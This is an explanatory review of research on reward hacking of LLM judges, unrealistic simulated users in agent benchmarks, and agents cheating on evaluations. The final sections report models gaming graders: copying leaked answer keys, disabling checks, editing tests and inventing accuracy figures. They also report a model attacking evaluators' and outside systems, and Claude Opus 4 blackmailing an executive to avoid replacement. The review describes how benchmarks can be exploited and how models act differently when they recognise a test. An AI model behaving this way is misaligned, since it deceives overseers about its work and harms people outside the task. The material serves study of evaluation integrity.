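*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, by Haosen Wang, examines a less obvious exploit than a lone "{", which a person would spot immediately. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the six of the 12 policy and judge combinations that used Qwen2.5 judges. Accuracy is measured on 200 problems that the policies hadn't trained on, and acceptance is the share of answers to those problems that the judge accepted.

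| Policy | Judge | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Steps until 30% fooled | Final fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 | 98% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 | 82% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 | 37% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 17 | 97% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 23 | 65% |
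| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 45 | 41% |

The fooled share is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate, as a percentage of the largest rise possible. For example, the 3B judge accepted 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at first and 86% later. That is a rise of 59 points out of a possible 73, so the fooled share is about 80%.

Average accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. To check whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with rewards for answers that were actually correct. The 1.5B policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards had limited its improvement. The 0.5B policy's gain of 2.2 points could have been chance, so the 7B judge may not have caused that policy's flat accuracy. The weaker judges probably did cause its steep falls, because its accuracy stayed at about 32% when the rewards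 were correct.

The training records would have hidden this problem. As the 0.5B policy trained with the 7B judge, the share of its training answers that were correct rose from 23% to 47%. Most of this rise came from the policy randomly departing less often from its most likely answer, which was hardly more accurate than before.

Wang found no "{" or "Thought process:" among the exploits he examined. In one, the 1.5B policy had to add up the pictures drawn by three people. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 answers that had fooled judges, the first mistake was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54.

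A policy needs much less exploration to find fluent errors that a judge accepts than to find degenerate strings. In the first steps with the 3B judge, about 76% of the 0.5B policy's training answers were wrong, and the judge initially accepted 27% of wrong answers, so about 13 of the 64 answers per step would have been wrong but accepted from the beginning. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the planted strings that policies learned to exploit initially appeared in about two or more rewarded answers out of 256. This difference helps explain why Wang's judges began to fail within 50 steps, while the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment took about 450 steps to exploit "{".

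Whether a judge has the correct answer probably affects which exploits appear. Lyu and colleagues' judges had it and were good at rejecting ordinary wrong answers, so their main weakness was accepting strange strings. A judge without the correct answer can only assess whether a solution looks right. A simple rule can reject a string like "{" but not a plausible mistake, and using several judges doesn't remove the problem either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

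### The judge's quality or the gap?

Researchers disagree about why some judges fail sooner than others. One explanation is the gap in capability between policy and judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model the success of oversight as a function of both sides' capabilities in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. The competing explanation is that only the judge's own quality matters.

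Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test these accounts, and both are evidence against the one based on the size gap between judge and policy. In one, the 3B judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge had 4.9 times as many as the 1.5B policy. If the size gap determined how long a judge lasted, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, the 3B judge was 30% fooled after 17 steps and the 7B judge after 45. At a threshold of 50%, which Wang had specified beforehand, the difference was larger, at 26 steps against 90.

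Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones before training tended to have a lower final fooled share (rank correlation −0.69). This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose more accurate judge was the one that failed. The type of exploit may explain the difference. A test on ordinary wrong answers measures the weakness that fluent errors exploit, not how a judge responds to "{". Wang's judges were also general-purpose models without verifier training, and their quality varied between model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final fooled share was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

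Twelve combinations can't settle the dispute. Wang measured the gap as the judge's quality minus the policy's accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's quality minus one of two constants, so the two explanations make very similar predictions. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, but the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Comparing the two policies under the same judge doesn't help much either, because the larger policy took longer than the smaller one to fool the 3B judge, but both took about the same time to fool the 1.5B judge.

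The experiment also hardly tests the case that matters most to the gap account, in which the judge is clearly weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well (58.5% against 61%). Kenton and colleagues did study a weaker judge, and the policy exploited it faster when they weakened it further. But weakening the judge both lowered its quality and widened the gap, so the faster exploitation fits both accounts. A clearer test would keep one judge fixed and train policies against it that range from much weaker than the judge to much stronger.

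## How realistic are simulated users and settings?

In an interactive test, an agent's score depends on the simulated customer as well as the grader. If the simulated customer is more patient or better organised than real customers, an agent can score well without being able to handle them, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Training with such a customer also rewards habits that may work only in simulation.

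### How a τ-bench conversation runs

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the customer. It receives a written instruction that the agent can't see, with an identity, a request and some preferences. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The tools are ordinary program functions, so the same call on the same database always has the same result. The conversation ends when the customer model writes a stop marker, and a program then compares the final database with the expected one.

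This comparison works only if each instruction allows a single correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, the designers ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent more than 40 times on each of the 115 retail tasks and inspected those it rarely or never solved. They also measured how consistently an agent solves the same task when the conversation varies. GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have produced eight successes in a row only 2% of the time, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

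The successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). This resembles technical support, where both sides have to act.

### People in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the US play the usually simulated customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

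To compare the simulators with people, they built the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these cover the customer's behaviour. For each feature, such as the share of messages that are polite, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the participants' value. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that models and people give the agent afterwards.

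| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (politeness, message length) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information (how much, how early) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification (doubts, questions) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors (frustration, blame, changes of plan) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
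| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

The column for people shows how closely separate groups of participants matched each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators.

The simulated customers were too polite, too wordy and too forthcoming. Human participants wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer. In a task about returning an air purifier, the participant gave a name and postcode only when the agent asked for them, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full, courteous sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and offered to add bags to that reservation instead.

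The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the real customers. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode". The size of this effect varies, though. GPT-4o had a very unnatural style but scored 90.4 on the success-rate part of the index, close to the 91.9 that separate groups of people scored against each other. This suggests that a customer who sounds artificial can still produce roughly the right success rate, although this part of the index averages over many tasks, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out.

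Simulators were less reliable as judges of the agent. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range, and it also overestimated how much customers would want to use the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

The study is limited because its participants were acting out a customer's request and had nothing at stake. The index also identifies behaviour by matching words and phrases, and it counts expressions of frustration anywhere in the conversation, even when the agent made no error. The ranking of simulators doesn't seem to depend much on the agent, since it stayed largely the same for five simulators when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.2 as the agent.

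### What the database check misses

The participants also said whether the agent had completed their task, and their answers were only weakly associated with τ-bench's reward (0.168 on a scale from 0, no association, to 1, perfect association). They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned full reward. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were nearly the same for rewarded and unrewarded conversations.

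Some of this disagreement is reasonable. A customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record or broke a company rule, so a satisfied customer doesn't prove the program was wrong. An agent may also be right to refuse a request, and τ-bench gave full reward in 81% of the cases where people said policy had prevented the task. Some of the benchmark's expected outcomes are also wrong, which adds to the mismatch. Still, a developer who trains only on this reward learns almost nothing about whether customers find the agent efficient or pleasant.

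### Why a better assistant can be a worse customer

Zhou and colleagues tested whether stronger models imitate customers better by comparing the index with models' Chatbot Arena ratings. They found a reliable link only within OpenAI's GPT series.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) attribute unrealistic simulated users to how developers train assistants. Training rewards complete, well-organised and helpful replies, while real users write fragments, leave things out and reveal what they want gradually. In one test, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question, which a user who needed the answer couldn't do. The smaller GPT-4o mini stayed in role 80% of the time.

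A capable model may also know more than the person it is playing. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) had models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

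Luna's reactions depended more on whether the assistant was right than real users' reactions did. Luna objected 16% of the time when the assistant endorsed a correct belief and 58% of the time when it endorsed a mistaken one. In the second case, Luna was often arguing against the belief of the user it was playing. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees anything fall in. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

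This matters for sycophancy tests, which check whether a model gives in when a simulated user disagrees with it. A simulator like Luna applies pressure mainly when the model is wrong, so the test misses cases where a user insists on a mistake. When simulating users, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement about as much as real users did, but Sonnet pushed back after half of all challenges, far more often than real users. Another language model labelled the reactions and judged which beliefs were correct, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

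A simulator can be too agreeable in one setting and too argumentative in another, so Luna's readiness to object is consistent with the excessive politeness in τ-bench. A τ-bench customer has a request but no opinion to defend, whereas Huang selected conversations in which the user had stated an opinion.

### Which users simulators represent worst

A single simulated customer also stands in for people who communicate in different ways. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. They recruited about 40 people for most groups and sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels. For each group, they averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers across these levels.

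In the US, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English (SAE) speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. The difference in success was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers), but that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap between simulated and real results was 18.9 points for both AAVE speakers and Indian participants, and 13.0 for SAE speakers. Kenyan and Nigerian participants fell in between.

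The simulated results were the same for every group, so a developer who tested only with the simulator would have missed that the agent served some people worse.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks. The agent had failed these tasks in all five simulated runs but succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. Part of this difference probably comes from how they chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row 33% of the time, so some tasks would look impossible by chance. The choice of tasks can't explain the differences between groups, because every group had the same tasks.

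An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap that large could reverse the ranking of two agents tested with different simulators.

Simulators also seem to misrepresent people who decide not to buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with 2,790 real sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept weighing the offer 75% of the time, while real customers did so 45% of the time. A sales agent trained on these simulated customers would get too little practice with people who lose interest.

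### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

The easiest fix to try is telling the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, then compared it with people on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

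Another approach is to give the simulator a profile of a particular person. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on maths problems or documents with one of nine assistants and rated it. GPT-4o extracted a profile of each user, and a simulator with that profile repeated the task. GPT-4o also rated the assistant in these simulated conversations. Adding profiles raised the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. It also shortened the simulator's maths messages from about 90 words to 24, closer to the 16 words people used.

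This fix was checked against real people, but the profiles came from the same conversations as the human ratings. A profile might therefore include signs of how well the assistant had done. For example, if a user was curt because the assistant kept failing, the profile may describe a curt person, and the simulated user will then be curt with a good assistant too. Dou and colleagues then used their simulators to rank 18 assistants, including newer models such as GPT-5 that none of the participants had used.

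Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write as a user. They used about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the user's messages from a short summary of what the user wanted. UserLM-8b resembled recorded users much more than GPT-4o did. An AI-text detector gave its messages an average 80% probability of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. UserLM-8b was also much better than GPT-4o at recognising when to end a conversation.

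When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user on 65 maths and coding tasks, the assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't run these tasks with human users. UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the original task far more often than GPT-4o did, which might have made the tasks harder than real users would. In the τ-bench comparison with people, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user.

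*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used an automated search to create less cooperative simulated customers. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates personas, such as a distracted commuter or a privacy-conscious sceptic. The search kept versions whose conversations a classifier labelled as human and whose personas covered the range of real behaviour. In a blind test, 16 people judged the resulting customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

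The researchers also tested whether these personas improved training. They fine-tuned one agent on successful conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%. The paper describes this as a 23% improvement, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is about seven percentage points. If the chats were independent and split evenly between the agents, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, so the gain could be due to chance. The second agent took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the first. This is the most direct test of the fixes described here, because it measured whether an agent trained on better simulated users served real users better.

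### When the realism score becomes the target

The personas in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also show how Goodhart's law applies to simulators. For ordinary chats, the search raised the classifier's estimated probability that the simulated user was human to 0.990, about the same as for real people (0.989). But on the four behavioural parts of the User-Sim Index, the personas averaged 49.7, compared with 81.4 for people. The classifier had learned to tell people from the standard simulator, so a simulated user could probably pass as human just by being unlike that simulator.

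Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, point out that one common measure of naturalness favours these personas because the search used the same features. They also compared several simulators, including one of their own, and found that the most human-sounding ones weren't necessarily the best at reproducing agents' successes and failures with people. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trained a simulator with GRPO and evaluated it partly with the rubrics that had supplied its reward. This overlap is less worrying because people checked 500 samples per measure and mostly agreed with the LLM judge (κ of at least 0.72), but a rubric can still leave out important aspects of behaviour.

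*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested what realism scores miss by planting ten faults in a simulator. The faults included approving broken work, favouring one agent, pursuing the wrong goal and stopping too early. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index caught none of them, and three other sets of measures caught five or six each. None of the four detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranking.

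The test put the index at a disadvantage, because the index was designed for customer service and these conversations were about making apps, documents and games. The index also compares average behaviour, so it is unlikely to detect that a simulated user has the wrong goal. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own set of measures, which caught all ten faults, but they had also chosen the faults. They counted a fault as caught if any one measure in a set fell reliably, which favours sets with many measures. Some of their measures also failed. For example, when the simulator was changed to stop too early, its behaviour looked more like that of real users, because the unmodified simulator talked for too long.

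### When a model also generates the world

In τ-bench, a language model simulates the customer, but the database is real software. Some environments also use a model to generate the software's responses. Given the current state and the agent's action, the model writes what happens next, such as a new web page, the output of a command or an error message. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these "text world models", describes one method in which a language model plays the user, the agent and the environment. The method produced more than 90,000 steps of training data from a few examples, without using the real environment.

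A world simulated by a language model is easy to build, but its mistakes can lead to rewards for invalid actions. Suppose an agent asks for a refund on an order that doesn't exist. Real software would return an error, but the model may write "Refund issued" because refund requests usually end that way. If the verifier relies on that message, the agent earns full reward, and GRPO makes the same invalid request more likely next time. A more accurate judge reading the same record wouldn't correct this, because the verifier read the record correctly and the error is in the simulated world.

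Small errors also build up over a long task. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in structured text games. If errors were independent, the chance of making none would be 74% over 30 steps and only 37% over 100. Errors may do more harm than this suggests, because the model predicts each new state from the previous one and can carry a mistake forward. An agent in training may also learn to reach situations the model gets wrong if they lead to reward.

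Developers can limit the damage from simulation errors by having the language model write a program that acts as the environment. The program may contain bugs, but it applies the same rules every time, and developers can inspect and test it. For web pages, some systems predict only what an action changes, which leaves less text to get wrong. Another method has the agent predict the next state during practice in the real environment, then replaces wrong predictions with what actually happened.

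The best check is to try the trained agent outside the simulation. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) trained an agent that locates objects and asks a user, played by Gemini, which one they mean. On 50 tasks it succeeded 29 times with Gemini and 27 times with a person, although the person's answers averaged 4 words and Gemini's 30. The extra failures occurred mainly when the short answers didn't identify the object clearly. The similar success rates are encouraging, but 50 tasks are too few to rule out a gap of ten percentage points or more, and the test replaced only the simulated user.

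### Do models recognise a test?

An unrealistic setting can also distort results if the model recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently. A model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so recognition and behaviour change each need separate evidence.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The study measured the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing would give 0.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83 and people 0.92. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed an ordinary chat. But asking the question raises the possibility of a test, so these results don't measure how often models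 suspect a test unprompted.

*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two cases in which the model recognised a test unprompted. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. After long, unsuccessful searches, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that its question came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the benchmark's code online and decrypted the answer key. Recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, because it stopped researching the question and looked for the key instead. Anthropic had told it to find the answer and had not forbidden looking for the key.

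A model may behave better in a safety test than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is a correlation, and the same features of a run might have influenced both the statement and the decision to blackmail.

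Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. This is better evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour, though the suppression may also have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning.

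## How do agents score well in an environment without doing the task?

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two ways an agent can cheat. In solution contamination, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 did this when it got hold of BrowseComp's answer key. In grader gaming, a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task.

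### Cheating in CAISI's own tests

CAISI had a language model search the records of its past tests for both kinds of cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. Solution contamination occurred on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. In each puzzle, the agent must find a weakness in some software to recover a secret string. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards, and GPT-5 passed three times by finding one online, while o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair, in which someone had already fixed the bug.

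In the clearest example of grader gaming, o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check inside a program fail, but it disabled the check instead. The CVE-Bench benchmark asks agents to exploit a specific known weakness, but in some tasks the grader counts the exploit as successful if the server stops responding. Some models overwhelmed the server with data and never used the weakness.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
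|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman give these rates as lower bounds, and failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which also failed because the grader restores the original files before running them.

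### Eight benchmarks and no tasks solved

CAISI's rates depend on what the agents happened to try. A UC Berkeley team investigated how much a deliberate attacker could gain in *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, published in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of the eight benchmarks, after rounding in one case. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer.

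The following month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described BenchJack, the team's tool for automating such audits. BenchJack uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, look for flaws and write an exploit. The exploit has to go through the official test procedure and use only information and actions that a model would have during the test. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, this time including OSWorld.

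Three broad kinds of flaw made these exploits possible:

- **Answers within reach.** The agent can get at the reference solution during the test, as in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks.
- **Checks that don't test correctness.** A scorer may only look for certain words, for example, or for some property that is easier to produce than a solution.
- **Tests the agent can alter.** The agent and the grader may share an environment, or the grader may trust results that the agent's own code can influence. SWE-bench Verified had this problem, and so did Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line.

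BenchJack reported 219 flaws. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affected every task was enough for a near-perfect score. None of the ten exploits depended mainly on fooling an LLM judge, so developers can't prevent gaming just by replacing a judge with a program. This isn't evidence that judges are safer, because nearly all of these benchmarks grade with programs.

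These audits prove that the benchmarks are exploitable, but not that any model on their leaderboards cheated. BenchJack studied the grading code first, which an agent usually can't do. The agents in CAISI's records tried to tamper directly with SWE-bench's tests and failed, though the Berkeley team later found another way that worked.

At least one published score depended on such a flaw. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from later fixes stored in the projects' version history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. The objection is also weaker in training, because a policy can find a flaw by chance and training then reinforces exploiting it.

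### What agents do when nobody asks them to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty. The agents could search the web. An LLM judge reviewed all 1,518 records, a program scanned them for suspicious searches and commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

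With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs and cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Every model cheated except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no puzzles. Of the 167 runs with any cheating, 161 involved a web search for the flag or a published solution.

The researchers then repeated the test with two different instructions:

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes that involved cheating | Runs passed without cheating |
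|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Solve the puzzle legitimately and don't look up the flag or solution | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Cheating means automatic failure, with a list of banned actions | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that cheating inflated scores by up to five times, but a model that looks up a solution may not need it. With no instruction against cheating, GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles and cheated on eight of them, which is the five-fold case. After the milder instruction, it passed eleven and cheated on two, so it could evidently solve most of these puzzles itself. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 passes, then passed 20 without cheating when told not to cheat.

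A better estimate of the inflation compares the original pass rate with the clean pass rate after the milder instruction. For the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, these rates are 42.4% and 36.0%, a difference of about 6 points rather than the 15 that the researchers report. The actual inflation could be larger if the audit missed some cheating in the second condition.

The first condition is also weak evidence that models are willing to break rules, because the agents had a search tool and no rule against using it. The strictest instruction is a better test. Under it, eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating, and in seven cases a model mentioned the rule before breaking it. Runs with prohibited web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent searched its own test environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the environment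 this way only after the strictest instruction. However, each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, so small changes in a single model may be due to chance. In a blog post also called *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the instructions increased cheating in four models, but the full paper treats such increases as noise.

Instructions don't always help this much. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from a 2025 test by the research group METR. Agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when it included "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it asked for methods the designer probably intended. The reported rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt, so these differences may be due to chance too. Still, cheating didn't drop as it did in Dreadnode's study.

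The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents rules from the start. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or the rules prohibited it. An LLM monitor checked runs of hacking tests similar to Cybench and found cheating attempts by all five models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI considers these lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The rates include failed attempts, and AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing scores, so the rates don't mean that its published results are inflated.

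A set-up mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat until its attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems triggered a security alert. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked outside systems, including those of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, apparently to get a better score.

Agents also cheat on ordinary office and programming work with no internet access. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as analysing logs and building small prediction models. Each task could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. One task was to find certain entries in a large log file, which would take about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy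 figures for a prediction model and submitted an empty file in place of the model. In its written reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission in the time available.

Cheating rates in Thaman's benchmark ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a model with a measured rate of 0% could have a true rate of a few percent. Models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks.

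Some of the highest rates come from software tasks. Rogero reports that in June 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out.

In 2026, METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a METR test, sometimes by trying to steal the grading criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its main set of software tasks, so METR did not consider Sol's score on them a robust measure of its abilities.

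### Why the rates differ so much

These rates range from 0% to 95%, partly because the researchers used different denominators. On Cybench, CAISI reports that 0.3% of all runs succeeded through cheating, while Dreadnode reports that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The Dreadnode figure comparable to CAISI's 0.3% is 15.4%, which is its 78 cheated passes divided by all its runs without an instruction.

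A fifty-fold difference remains. Dreadnode counted any pass in which the agent had searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even if the search found nothing useful, while CAISI counted a run only if cheating produced the solution. CAISI's records also came from older models, which had to reach the web through general programming tools. Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool.

Internet access has a large effect. Only 15 of Dreadnode's 506 runs without an instruction (3.0%) involved searching the test environment for the answer, which is within the range Thaman found with no network. Agents that couldn't search the web might have searched the environment more often, so 3.0% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Dreadnode's agents would cheat offline.

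Explicit rules also affect how often agents try to cheat. Dreadnode and AISI both tested the three models in the table, which shows the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat.

| Model | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, milder instruction | Dreadnode, strictest instruction | AISI, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
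| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

AISI's rates are much closer to Dreadnode's rates with an instruction than without one. Each puzzle accounts for 4.3 points of Dreadnode's rates, so the smaller differences mean little.

Cheating rates vary by task even when the same organisation does the testing. In METR's 2025 work, cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in over 30% on research engineering tasks. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on certain research tasks where the agent could see the scoring function. Those tasks may also have been harder, so it is hard to separate the effect of seeing the scoring function from that of difficulty.

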